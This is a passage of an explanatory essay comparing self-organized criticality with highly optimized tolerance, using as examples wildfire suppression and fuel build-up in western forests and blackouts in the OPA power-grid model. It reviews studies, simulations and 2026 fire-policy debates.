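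HOT therefore implies that suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely only when protection is transferred from elsewhere, not when it is added. The new resource in the example isn't badly spent, although sharing it out in the same proportions as before would have lowered the rarest loss as well, to 10.4. In a real organisation it can be hard to tell an addition from a transfer, because a new safety programme may have its own money and still take up the time of the same few engineers. A patch to a language model poses a similar problem, since it changes parameters that other behaviour also depends on.

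Near the best allocation the average loss is nearly flat, so moderate errors in either direction, such as this transfer, raise it only slightly. *Optimization and variability can coexist*, a 2025 paper on biological systems, similarly finds that near-optimal performance does not require finely tuned parameters, in examples ranging from the control of gene expression to large neural networks. This counts against a reading of HOT in which small parameter errors would badly degrade any optimised system. But the tolerance concerns performance on the problem that selection acted on. In the budget example, too, a transfer that raises the average loss by 2% under the expected hazards raises it by about 50% after they change.

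### Risk-averse design

So far the planner has minimised the average loss, which counts one loss of 10 the same as ten losses of 1. Most people would not want to run a forest or a bank that way. If the planner minimises the average squared loss instead, a loss of 10 counts as much as 100 losses of 1, and the best allocation makes resources proportional to the cube root of probability. The rarest loss, which is also the worst, falls by 44%, from 13.5 to 7.6, while the average loss rises by about 6%, from 1.82 to 1.92.

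Newman and colleagues found an even better bargain in the forest. They scored each outcome with a standard formula from economics for the value of what remains after a loss,

u(s) = (1 − s)^k / k

where s is the burned fraction of the forest. With k = 1, the planner cares only about the average yield, as in HOT. Lower values of k give more weight to large fires. With k = −5, for example, a fire that burns half the forest is about 45 times as bad as one that burns a tenth of it, instead of five times. For any negative k, the probability of losing the whole forest falls to zero.

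They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with sparks that followed a bell curve. The average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary HOT design, 0.900 with k = −3 and 0.888 with k = −5. With k = −5, the power law held over only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes, and larger fires were much rarer than the power law would predict. They called such designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations". They warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models, including the probability-loss-resource model, and it is a little larger in the example above.

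This result means that optimisation produces the power law only if the designer is indifferent to risk, or at least behaves that way. Newman and colleagues suggest that people, who mostly dislike risk, would tend to choose COLD designs, while blind evolution might maximise yield. A public utility that answers for large blackouts could therefore end up with a different tail from a firm whose losses beyond some point fall on others, even if both optimise equally well.

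Newman and colleagues conjecture that risk aversion also helps against surprises, because the largest patches are smaller and a gap between two of them exposes less forest to the fire. They did not test this, but the budget example is consistent with it. When the probabilities change to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the design that minimised squared loss under the original probabilities has an average loss of 3.64, compared with 5.35 for the design that minimised average loss. Minimising higher powers of the loss moves the allocation closer to equal shares. A planner who cares only about the worst class chooses exactly equal shares, which give a loss of 3 in every class and require no estimate of the probabilities.

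Engineers often use a cruder method, which Carlson and Doyle describe as backing off from the peak yield. The forester plants fewer trees than the calculated optimum. In their example of a less dense forest, many trees near the likely sparks have empty cells on all four sides, so one stray tree does less damage. This is the same as keeping a larger margin, and it reduces the yield every year to protect against errors that may never occur.

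### Many designers, each with a small plot

It is unrealistic to assume that a single planner optimises a whole forest or power grid. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots, each with a separate owner. Each owner planted to maximise the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus the cost of planting. Owners revised their plots in response to one another over many rounds, so the simulation approached a state in which nobody could gain by changing their own plot alone. The number of owners ranged from one, which is ordinary HOT, to 16,384, one for each cell.

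The problem is easiest to see in a single row of 10,000 cells, with lightning equally likely everywhere and planting costing nothing. One owner of the whole row does best by leaving one cell empty after every 99 trees. If every cell has its own owner, at most one cell in the row stays empty. Each owner gains from planting as long as the tree has any chance of survival, and ignores that the tree connects those on either side. A single strike can then burn the entire row.

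On the two-dimensional grid, large fires became steadily more common as the number of owners grew. With very many owners, fire sizes no longer followed a power law, but the tail was heavier than under a single owner. Yet the forest performed surprisingly well with fewer than about 256 owners. Neighbours often built firebreaks that protected both, and owners cleared land along their borders to keep out fires from badly protected plots. Up to 1,024 owners, these extra firebreaks left the forest with fewer trees than a single owner would have planted.

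Dividing the forest among more owners also made the firebreaks less specialised. A single owner put nearly all of them near the lightning, whereas only 16 owners spread them almost evenly over the grid. Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning to random places and measured again. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners suffered less from the move than the forest with one.

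The middle range thus had more large fires than HOT under the expected lightning, but coped better with unexpected lightning. A record of failures in normal conditions would make the single owner's forest look better, and would not show how badly it does when conditions change. The middle range's advantage came from firebreaks that owners built for selfish reasons and that happened to be useful elsewhere, so the result does not support divided control in general. When plots shrank to four cells, only the owners closest to the lightning still built firebreaks, because the others found them not worth the land.

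### Telling the two theories apart

SOC and HOT both produce power laws, and the exponent doesn't settle which one is responsible. HOT is hard to refute this way because its models can give different exponents. The probability-loss-resource model gives 3/2 on a flat surface, the same as the sandpile on most networks, while the continuous forest model of Newman and colleagues gives 5/2. Manning and colleagues trace the difference between these two HOT models to the supply of barriers, with the lower exponent where barriers are sparse and the higher one where they are dense.

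Supporters of both theories cite wildfires as evidence. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, published in 2025, compared 64 size distributions with the predictions of an SOC model. It found about 80% nearly consistent with the model and lists forest fires among the successes. Manning and colleagues say HOT also accounts for wildfires, along with power outages and the sizes of web files.

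Experiments would be more informative than size records. Carlson and Doyle suggest rearranging a few parts, changing the conditions at the boundary or replacing specialised parts with random ones. If the system's behaviour changes radically, it is probably HOT. Nobody can run such experiments on a national power grid, but grids and forests change over time, and the two theories predict different effects from those changes.

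| Question | Self-organized criticality (SOC) | Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) |
|---|---|---|
| What does suppressing small failures do to the rate of large ones? | Raises the rate of the largest once load has built up, if small failures were the main way for load to leave | Nothing, if the protection is an addition; raises the rate or size of large ones, if people take it from rare hazards |
| Do small failures relieve anything? | Yes, they remove stored load | No |
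| Does the trigger matter? | Little: the same kind of trigger can start a small cascade or a huge one, depending on the load around it | A lot: large losses come from triggers that designers thought rare or did not foresee, and from flaws in the barriers |
| Which remedy works? | Removing load by another route, or releasing it in small failures | More protection against rare hazards, risk-averse design, a larger margin and a search for flaws |
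| Which observation would tell them apart? | Large failures become more frequent after a long quiet period, with the same triggers and the same design | Large failures become more frequent after the hazards or the design change, however many small failures came before |

The last row requires records of load and triggers as well as failures. After a long quiet period, people may also run a system harder or spend less on rare hazards, and either would look like SOC in a list of only dates and sizes. An investigator would need to know whether load had built up and whether anyone had moved protection during that period.

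In both theories, a minor trigger can start a very large failure, and rare, large failures account for much of the total loss. Under either theory, a fall in the number of small failures is weak evidence about the rate of large ones. Both also support running the system with more margin, which means less stored sand in the sandpile and fewer trees, with more empty cells between them, in the forest.

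A real system can have both problems at once. If a forest service builds most of its firebreaks where fires usually start and puts out small fires everywhere, a fire in an unexpected place will have few breaks in its way and more fuel to burn.

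## Wildfire suppression and the build-up of fuel

The argument that putting out small fires leads to worse ones applies most clearly to dry conifer forests, such as the ponderosa pine forests of the western United States. For centuries, a light fire burned through these forests every few years. It consumed fallen needles and dead wood and killed many saplings, while thick bark protected the older trees. Without these fires, dead wood accumulates and young trees fill the gaps. Flames can then climb the young trees into the crowns of the old ones, and a fire that spreads through the crowns can kill the whole stand.

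### Five centuries of fire in the Jemez Mountains

A tree that survives a light fire often keeps a scar, which researchers can date to the year using the tree's growth rings. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scars from more than 1,200 trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. They counted a fire as large if it scarred trees at a tenth or more of the sites, and found 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899. The longest gap between large fires in that period was 12 years. The next significant fire after 1899 was in 1977.

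Since 1995, fires have killed most or all of the trees on about a quarter of this 240,000-hectare landscape, and at about a third of the sites where researchers sampled fire-scarred trees. Before 1900, patches of such severe fire were generally smaller than 300 hectares. To test whether fires like the modern ones could have happened earlier, Wion and colleagues repeatedly placed the modern severe patches at random on the map. Severe fire hit at least one site in every simulation, and in more than 99% of them it destroyed at least a fifth of the sites within 30 years. Since trees at these sites had survived fires for centuries, burning on this scale is very unlikely to have occurred there between 1500 and the modern fires. The test depends on the sites being representative, but researchers can only sample places where old scarred trees survive.

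This is good evidence that severe fires became more common after the light ones stopped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of firefighting. Livestock ate the grass that had carried light fires, and Indigenous people's regular burning largely ended when settlers forced them off their land. The climate has also become warmer and drier. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* cites an estimate that variation in the dryness of the air explains 56% of the variation in burned area across the western United States from 1984 to 2020. Fuel could still have a large effect, because it changes slowly and would explain little of the year-to-year variation even if it made every dry year worse.

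The answer also depends on whether "large" refers to the area of a fire or to the damage it does. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,851 fire-scar sites in the United States and Canada with maps of recent fires. At the rate before 1880, these sites would have burned 4,346 times between 1984 and 2022, but they burned only 989 times, or 23% as often. In 2020, the worst recent year, 6% of the sites burned, which was about the yearly average before 1880. In 1748, 29% burned. *Size of modern megafire not unprecedented and a cumulative fire deficit persists* (Guiterman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) found that several historical fires in Arizona were about as large as the state's largest modern one.

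Fires that burn very large areas are no more frequent in most of these forests than they were before 1880. But in places like the Jemez Mountains, the area where fire kills nearly all the trees has increased. The fuel argument is about this kind of large failure, and it doesn't apply to every forest. Wion and colleagues note that severe fires have always occurred in high-elevation spruce and fir forests and in many lodgepole pine forests, where the tree species can recover from them.

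### A forest with a fire brigade

In 2011, David Newman (not the Newman who reviewed power laws), Benjamin Carreras and colleagues, who mostly study blackouts, used a simple forest model to show how firefighting can be counterproductive. Fire spreads between neighbouring trees on a grid, as in Carlson and Doyle's forest, but here trees grow back at random and there are no planned firebreaks. The density of trees settles by itself, like the load in the sandpile. When the modellers added a fire brigade that put out small fires, the forest became denser and the distribution of fire sizes developed a heavier tail.

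A balance like the one for sand explains much of this. Suppose that at each step an empty cell grows a tree with probability p, and lightning strikes each tree with probability f. If trees fill a fraction ρ of the cells, new trees appear at a rate of p(1 − ρ) per cell, and fires start at a rate of fρ. Once the density has stopped drifting, fires must burn as many trees as grow, so

mean fire size = (p/f) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

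On a large grid, ρ settles at about 0.4. If p is 1,000 times f, the average fire burns about 1,500 trees. If a brigade stops a random nine in ten fires at the first tree, the effect is nearly the same as making lightning ten times rarer. About as many trees burn as before, but in a tenth as many fires, so the remaining fires must average about 15,000 trees.

The model leaves out much of what limits a real fire. It has no weather, and only fire removes its trees, which never rot or get cut down. Real crews can also slow a fire that has already grown large. Suppression can therefore reduce the total area that burns in real forests, at least until enough fuel builds up to overwhelm the crews. Under the model's balance, the burned area cannot stay lower unless the forest is denser.

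### Which fires escape

The build-up of fuel, or suppression paradox, takes decades to have an effect. Kreider and colleagues simulated only the suppression bias described earlier, which has an immediate effect because the fires that escape the crews are mainly extreme ones.

Each simulated fire began on a random day of a 150-day season, on a slope with uniform fuel. It could smoulder for up to three days, and it spread only if the fuel was dry enough. It then grew as an ellipse, longer and narrower in strong wind. Kreider and colleagues ran every ignition under five policies. One had no suppression. Under three others, crews reached the fire after four hours, two hours or one hour. The larger and more intense the fire was when they arrived, the less likely they were to contain it. If it escaped, they could still hold back part of its spread each day, but almost none once it was very intense.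 The fifth policy, called progressive, reversed part of this pattern.

The researchers simulated 1,000 ignitions at each of 25 fuel levels under five suppression policies, and repeated this 40 times, for a total of 5 million fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of dryness. The fuel and dryness ranges each represented 240 years of change. Under maximum suppression, with crews arriving after one hour, average severity was 0.22 higher than with no suppression, on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3. Without suppression, fuel would have to build up for 102 years to raise severity by the same amount.

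The figure of 102 years depends on how fast fuel builds up. Kreider and colleagues assumed a slow rate, at which a century adds about 3.7 tonnes per hectare of one class of dead wood to a typical load of 11.2 tonnes, an increase of about a third. If fuel builds up twice as fast, suppression has the same effect as only about 51 years of build-up.

Of the four quantities from the beginning, the simulation supports a rise in only one, plus a rise in one kind of average:

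| Quantity | Maximum suppression compared with none |
|---|---|
| Share | Rises: the largest 1% of fires make up 91% of the burned area instead of 4% |
| Average | Average severity rises, but average fire size falls |
| Rate of large fires | Cannot rise, because suppression never makes any simulated fire larger |
| Total | Burned area falls |

The result in the third row follows from the simulation's design. Each unsuppressed fire is paired with a suppressed fire that starts in the same place and weather, and which crews can only make smaller. The simulation therefore cannot show that suppression makes large fires more frequent.

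Under maximum suppression, burned area doubled with every 19 years of fuel build-up, compared with every 94 years without suppression. Crews stop most fires when there is little fuel but fewer as it accumulates, so burned area grows quickly from a low base. In a suppressed forest, fuel would build up and burned area would rise with it, while a forest that burned regularly would stay near its starting fuel level. The suppressed forest might eventually burn more in total, but Kreider and colleagues did not connect the two effects in this way.

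Real records look similar in some respects. In the United States, crews contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares (300 acres), and 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. *There were fewer wildfires in recent years — but they're getting more intense* (Woodhouse, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 750,000 western wildfires over 30 years. In the second half of that period, the number of reported fires was 31% lower and the burned area 40% higher, so the average fire was about twice as large. The suppression bias alone cannot explain the larger burned area, because it never adds burned land. More fuel, a drier climate or both must have contributed.

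### Suppressing the more intense fires

Most firefighting removes a larger share of mild fire than of intense fire, which Kreider and colleagues call regressive suppression. In progressive suppression, crews let mild fires spread and concentrate on more intense ones, up to the intensity at which firefighting no longer works. In the simulation, these crews made no initial attack and worked only on fires that had already grown.

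With progressive suppression, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity averaged about 15–17% lower than with no suppression. Burned area doubled only every 133 years as fuel increased. The benefit was largest when conditions were not too extreme, because hotter and drier weather leaves fewer fires that crews can both reach and control.

Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is not always practical or safe. It would produce low levels of smoke more often, and people increasingly build homes in places that burn. A mild fire can also become intense if the wind rises, and by then it may be too large to stop. They suggest attacking fires near homes immediately and letting more fires burn in remote places. In their simulation, even moving from maximum to moderate suppression greatly reduced the bias.

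### The dispute over Californian shrublands

Chaparral, the dense evergreen shrubland of southern California, grows back after a fire and burns intensely again within decades. In 1983, the geographer Richard Minnich compared it with the same vegetation across the border in Baja California, Mexico, where the authorities did little to put out fires. Satellite images from 1972 to 1980 showed fewer but larger chaparral fires on the American side. Suppression had reduced the number of fires but not the area burned, as one would expect from the balance in the forest model.

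Minnich concluded that small fires had divided the Mexican chaparral into patches of different ages, so a new fire soon reached young growth that burned poorly. In California, large areas were uniformly old. The fires that escaped the crews there tended to do so in severe weather, an observation that was an early version of the suppression bias.

Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais disputed this in 1999, using Californian fire records back to 1910. They found that shrubland fires had not become fewer or larger, and that the area burned had not declined. Large fires did not depend on old vegetation. Fires were more frequent where more people lived, and the researchers suggested that firefighting had mainly offset the growing number of ignitions. If so, suppression had never reduced burning in the shrublands enough to cause an unusual build-up of fuel.

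Their record starts after organised firefighting had begun, so it doesn't show how fires burned without it. In 2001, Keeley and Fotheringham pointed to older accounts of very large fires, including one in 1889 that, by later estimates, burned more than 100,000 hectares in and around Orange County. They also attributed much of the contrast at the border to the Santa Ana winds, which carry hot, dry air from the interior to the coast and drive many of California's largest fires. They argued that these winds are less of a factor in Baja California. Minnich maintained that the winds cross the border too, and that fires in Baja California stay small because earlier ones have broken up the fuel.

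In 2004, Max Moritz, Keeley and colleagues found that in most of the Californian shrublands they studied, the chance of burning depended only weakly on the age of the vegetation. This seriously weakens the patchwork explanation, at least for fires in strong winds. Minnich's comparison is still valuable because landscapes without much suppression are rare, but it covers nine years and two areas that differ in more than their firefighting. Keeley and his colleagues have better evidence on the largest wind-driven fires.

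More burning could harm southern California's shrublands. AGU's *Nearly three-quarters of western US overdue for wildfires* (2025) describes a surplus of fire there, caused by human ignitions. If fires come too often, the shrubs may not grow back.

### Do past burns limit later fires?

Suppression can worsen later fires by letting fuel build up only if a fire today would have made later ones smaller or milder. *What Are the Limits to the Growth of Boreal Fires?* examined what stopped fires in eastern Siberia. Recent burns accounted for about 6% of the explanation where lightning starts most fires, and 14% where people start most of them and fires are more frequent. Similar analyses gave 3–10% in the United States but 42–96% in Portugal.

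These percentages can vary within one kind of vegetation, because a fire can stop at a recent burn only if it meets one, and after decades of suppression it may seldom do so. The Siberian results fit this explanation, since burns mattered more where fires were frequent. But they also mean that letting a few more fires burn may do little to stop the next large one.

The Catalan simulation in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* compared two kinds of firefighting. In active suppression, crews stopped a fire wherever it was spreading slowly enough. In opportunistic suppression, they relied on areas that had burned within the previous 15 years and had little fuel to help stop fires. Active suppression could offset the effect of a worsening climate and produced the reduction in burned area of up to about 89% described earlier. Opportunistic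 suppression generally had a weak effect.

This is evidence that strong firefighting can work for decades, but it doesn't rule out that fuel build-up eventually makes it fail. The model set each year's potential burned area in advance, using statistics for ordinary or unusually fire-prone years, and suppression could only reduce it. Old vegetation could make a fire spread faster and so be harder to stop, but extra fuel could not increase the potential burned area. The simulations also covered only a few decades.

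A past burn that doesn't stop a later fire may still make it less severe. In June 2026, The Washington Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* reported on a study that found that intentional fires and other mild ones can significantly lower the chance of extreme fire in the same places later. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution*, however, found no relationship in California's giant sequoia groves between the proportion of severe fire and the number of years since the previous fire. Its author argues that most other research finds either no relationship or less severe fire in forests that have gone longest without burning, and that hot, dry, windy weather matters more than fuel.

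In one respect, comparing stands with different fire histories is a better test than comparing centuries, as Wion and colleagues did, because all the stands burn in the modern climate. However, the stands that have gone longest without fire may be wetter or more sheltered, which would hide an effect of fuel. Trends in severely burned area are also mixed. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* lists significant increases in the southern Rockies and parts of Arizona and New Mexico, but none in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. In the Sierra Nevada, an increase found initially disappeared when researchers used more complete data.

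The fuel mechanism is well supported in some dry conifer forests, especially in the Southwest, but it does not apply everywhere. It is weakest where fuel grows back quickly or where extreme weather lets fire burn through vegetation of almost any age.

### The fire deficit and prescribed burning

Nearly 38 million hectares of the western United States are behind on burning, according to an estimate that Winslow Hansen of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies presented at a conference of the scientific society AGU in December 2025. The talk's abstract had given 59 million hectares, but Hansen's team later revised the figure, according to AGU. The team compared recent fires with historical intervals between fires, which researchers had reconstructed from evidence such as pollen and soil samples. To catch up within a decade, 3.8 million hectares of forest would have to burn each year, three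 times the forest area that burned in the record year of 2020.

The estimate measures how far burning has departed from history, not how much danger the missing fires have added. A hectare of dry pine forest that has missed ten light fires probably carries much more added risk than a hectare of wetter forest that has missed one severe fire. The estimate also doesn't imply that any fire would help, because a severe fire counts towards burned area but may turn the forest into shrubland.

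In prescribed burning, crews deliberately light a fire in a chosen place, usually in cool, damp weather in spring or autumn, to clear dead wood and undergrowth. Ski resorts similarly choose where and when to release built-up snow by setting off small avalanches. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* reviews earlier work and describes prescribed burning, alone or after mechanical thinning, as a fast and highly effective way to reduce the severity of later wildfires.

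The area burned this way is small compared with the deficit. According to *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (Sommer, 2026), the U.S. Forest Service burned more than 1.6 million acres (about 650,000 hectares) in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025, it burned only about 900,000 acres. Even 1.6 million acres is about a sixth of what the West would need each year by Hansen's estimate, and southern states have recently had twice as much prescribed fire as western ones. The agency attributed the drop mainly to unsuitable conditions in the Southeast and to staff being busy fighting wildfires. It had also lost 16% of its workforce in the first half of 2025.

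Firefighting and fuel removal thus compete for the same people. Sommer describes a possible cycle in which more extreme fires leave less time for prescribed burning, and the unburned fuel feeds even larger fires. This resembles the transfer of protection in the HOT budget example, except that here the neglected work also lets fuel build up.

Delaying a prescribed burn can leave a forest vulnerable to severe fire. The Teakettle Experimental Forest in California had not had a major fire since 1865. Researchers began to plan a prescribed burn there in 2020 and obtained more than $5 million, but the required environmental reviews delayed it. In August 2025, lightning started the Garnet Fire nearby. The fire burned all 3,200 acres of the experimental forest in one day and killed many of the old trees. In California's 2021 Caldor Fire, by contrast, the flames stayed on the ground in an area that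 the Forest Service had managed within the previous five years. Neither case has a control, so nobody knows how Teakettle would have burned after treatment or how the managed area would have burned without it.

A few prescribed burns escape control. After one did so in New Mexico in 2022, the Forest Service temporarily halted all prescribed burning nationwide. Managers have a strong incentive to postpone burns because an escaped fire is easy to see and to blame on someone, while there is no record of the severe fires that burning prevents.

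### Full suppression in 2026

After catastrophic fires early in the twentieth century, the Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should put out each fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Chaney (2026), in *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of*, writes that the rule left debris that fed more dangerous fires. The agency later let some fires burn in remote places, where they could remove fuel with little risk to people.

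Federal policy has turned back towards suppression. In April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior staff that the department's new U.S. Wildland Fire Service should put out every fire on public lands (Richards, 2026, *Burgum's wildfire mandate*). The U.S. Forest Service's *Chief's 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) also requires full suppression of every unplanned fire in the national forests, but it calls for prescribed burning in the areas of highest risk. USDA, the Forest Service's parent department, has told the agency to help remove barriers to such burning.

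Officials defend the policy by pointing to immediate danger. Burgum argued that small fires could become much more dangerous in this year's conditions. Snow and rain had been scarce, and three federal firefighters died in Colorado in June. Brian Fennessy, who heads the new service, asked critics to name a place in the West where they would want more fire (Richards, 2026, *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). In such a summer, a mild fire in a remote forest may intensify, which makes progressive suppression harder to carry out.

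Critics worry more about later summers. Johanna Nosal, a forester who spent 15 years at the Forest Service, told reporters that planned burning would never "scratch the surface" of the acreage that needs to burn each year. She called suppression a "year-to-year Band-Aid" that eventually fails when crews are short and the weather is bad (Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

Both sides could be right, because they are describing different periods. Forest Service chief Tom Schultz writes in his letter that 2025 had the most fires in the national forests since 2016, yet the burned area was only slightly more than half the ten-year average. If suppression caused this, it is a short-term success, but proponents of the fuel argument would also expect less area to burn in the early years. A better test would follow dry conifer forests for decades and compare, in similar weather, how much area burns severely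 each year where managers allow light fires and where they do not. Full suppression everywhere would rule out this test, because no forests would be left where light fires are allowed.

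## Power grids: upgrades, rising demand and blackouts

Growing demand reduces a power grid's spare capacity, and upgrades restore it. Nothing like dead wood accumulates in the grid between blackouts, but because engineers often upgrade the lines that took part in a blackout, a small one may protect the grid somewhat as a light fire protects a pine forest.

Dobson, Carreras, David Newman and Vickie Lynch studied this possibility with a computer model called OPA. The name stands for the places where its developers worked: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and Alaska.

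### A day in the OPA model

When a transmission line carries too much power, protective equipment disconnects ("trips") it. The power immediately shifts to other lines, some of which may be far away, whereas a toppled node in the sandpile affects only its neighbours.

OPA simulates a grid day by day:

1. Demand grows by a tiny fraction everywhere, and random fluctuations push it up or down from place to place.
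2. Each line has a small chance of failing by accident.
3. The model sets the output of every generator so as to meet demand within the limits of the generators and lines. It cuts off customers only if it has to.
4. Each line that has reached its limit may trip, with a fixed probability. If any line trips, the model goes back to step 3 with the lines that remain, and it repeats this until no more trip.
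5. If customers have lost more than a set fraction of total demand, the day counts as a blackout. Engineers then repair the lines involved and raise their limits slightly.
6. Generating capacity expands whenever the spare capacity falls below a set level.

A cascade in steps 3 and 4 represents minutes or hours, while growth and upgrades change the grid over years. The cut-off for counting a blackout in step 5 varies between studies. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (2020) uses a loss of one part in 100,000, while *Resilience and performance of the power grid with high penetration of renewable* (2020), which applies OPA to the Balearic Islands, uses one part in 1,000.

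In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) took several of the model's settings from American data. Demand grows by 0.005% a day, or about 1.8% a year, and an upgrade raises a line's limit by 7%. One upgrade therefore offsets about 3.7 years of growth.

### Critical loading

Dobson and colleagues illustrate the effect of loading with a simpler model of 1,000 identical components. Each starts with a random load between some minimum and 1, and fails when its load reaches 1. An initial disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each component that fails adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

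Raising the minimum load concentrates the loads in a narrower range just below the failure point, so each failure pushes more components past it. If the average load is 0.8, for example, loads range from 0.6 to 1, and each failure causes on average 1,000 × 0.0004 / 0.4 = 1 more, which is the critical point.

| Average load | Further failures per failure | Chance that nothing fails | Large cascades |
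|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Very rare, with an exponential tail |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Follow an approximate power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

OPA has a similar threshold when the grid stays fixed and demand slowly rises. At a critical loading, the average blackout size suddenly starts growing much faster, and blackout sizes follow a power law. A more detailed model from the University of Manchester, which includes some voltage effects, produced the same pattern on a realistic 1,000-node European grid.

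Once OPA includes upgrades, the grid approaches this threshold from either side. Below it, blackouts are rare, so engineers upgrade few lines and demand catches up with capacity. If loading rises above the threshold, frequent blackouts lead to many upgrades, which reduce the loading. In one run, the average loading settled at about 70% of the lines' limits, a figure nobody had chosen in advance.

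### Containing small overloads

The 2011 paper in which David Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson modeled a forest with a fire brigade also reported several experiments on preventing blackouts. In one, which used a standard test network of 118 nodes, they let operators keep overloaded lines from tripping as long as no more than 10 were overloaded at once.

After the grid had settled into a new balance, blackouts with 1 to 10 line outages were 40% less frequent. Those with no line outages or more than 10 were 110% more frequent, and the total fell by only 15%. These percentages imply that the first group originally made up about 83% of all blackouts:

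| Line outages in the blackout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 |
| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The second group also includes blackouts in which no line trips, but customers lose supply because generators and lines can't deliver enough power. These blackouts may be minor, so the 110% doesn't measure the rise in large blackouts alone. But when Dobson and colleagues plotted the results of this kind of experiment by number of outages, the larger cascades had clearly become more frequent.

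When operators contain a small overload, customers keep their power, but no one upgrades the lines and demand keeps growing, so more lines run close to their limits. Eventually, a disturbance overloads more than 10 lines at once. Operators can't contain it, and the failures cascade through a grid with little margin left.

This is hard to avoid in the model because line limits must grow as fast as demand in the long run, a balance like the one for sand. With the settings above, the average line therefore needs an upgrade every 3.7 years, and it gets one only by taking part in a blackout. Better operators don't change that requirement, so if fewer lines take part in small blackouts, loading rises until other blackouts lead to the missing upgrades.

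The trade-off depends on the rule that upgrades follow blackouts. Dobson and colleagues say that real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less intensely. If a utility contained a small overload and then strengthened the lines as though they had tripped, it could have fewer small blackouts without a rise in loading. If demand were flat, there would also be no growth to use up the grid's margin.

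### Thirteen years of apparent success

In another 2011 experiment, on a larger network, operators could contain up to 30 overloaded lines. The grid did better than before at first, and became worse only after more than 13 simulated years.

If demand grows by 1.8% a year, it rises by about 26% in 13 years, roughly the growth that used up the benefit. A real utility that reviewed such a measure after five or ten years would see fewer blackouts and probably extend it. By the time large blackouts became more common, most of the managers who approved the measure might have left, and the utility might blame new market rules, new power stations or different weather.

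Utilities can measure loading much sooner than they can measure the rate of large blackouts. If blackouts become rarer while average loading rises, the improvement may be temporary. Dobson and colleagues also proposed using records of ordinary cascades to estimate how many further failures each failure causes. A value rising towards 1 would be a warning before a very large blackout occurs. They described this method as still under development, and its accuracy depends on large cascades spreading in much the same way as small ones.

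### Measures with other side effects

Some measures in the 2011 experiments made small blackouts rarer and large ones more common, but making each overloaded line less likely to trip, regardless of the number of overloads, had the opposite effect. Better equipment or more careful maintenance might reduce the chance of tripping. A possible explanation for the result is that cascades end sooner, so each one leads to fewer upgrades, and it takes more cascades for upgrades to keep up with demand.

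More spare generating capacity made blackouts less frequent but larger. The extra capacity makes a sudden rise in demand less likely to leave customers short of power. But if blackouts prompt line upgrades, and the lines still need as many upgrades as before, each blackout must involve more lines.

The two measures had opposite effects on the risk of large blackouts, although both sound like improvements in reliability. A planner who counted only the total number of blackouts would prefer the spare generation.

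### The best size for a grid

Operators connect grids so that a region with a shortage can draw power from one with a surplus. Carreras and colleagues compared single connected grids of up to 1,600 nodes with groups of separate 100-node grids that had the same total number of nodes.

The connected grid had fewer blackouts than the separate grids, and its average blackout cut off about the same fraction of total demand. The separate grids had more medium-sized blackouts, and their distribution of blackout sizes had an exponential tail, because a cascade couldn't spread beyond the grid where it began. At 1,600 nodes, the connected grid had a clear power-law tail.

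To weigh these against each other, Carreras and colleagues assumed that cost equals power lost multiplied by duration, and that larger blackouts last proportionally longer. Cost then rises with the square of size. The best size depended strongly on how likely an overloaded line was to trip:

| Chance that an overloaded line trips | Size at which connection helps most (nodes) | Size at which separate grids become better (nodes) |
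|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 | About 500 |
| 3.7% | 332 | About 1,000 |
| 1.8% | 656 | More than 1,600 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 | More than 1,600 |

The last figure in the middle column is an extrapolation, since the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. The node counts also don't translate directly into the size of a real grid.

The result depends on the assumption that cost rises with the square of the power lost, and the exact square is a guess. If cost rose only in proportion to the power lost, the connected grid would always be better, because it has fewer blackouts and their average size is the same. Separate grids become better only if one blackout of a whole region is much worse than ten blackouts of a tenth of it. That is plausible, since hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks can draw on help from nearby in a small blackout but not in a very large one.

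### Do real grids organise themselves?

The main evidence for OPA is that its blackouts resemble real ones. Dobson and colleagues compared it with North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, whose sizes roughly follow a power law. The exponent for the real blackouts is between 1.3 and 2.0, depending on how size is measured, and an OPA run on a network of 382 nodes gave 1.6. Blackout records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China gave values from 1.6 to 1.9.

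The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because fifteen years of records contain few very large blackouts and several other models also fit the data. One is a HOT model, which fits the North American data better if it assumes that engineers misallocate some of their resources. Dobson and colleagues themselves call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance that OPA predicts.

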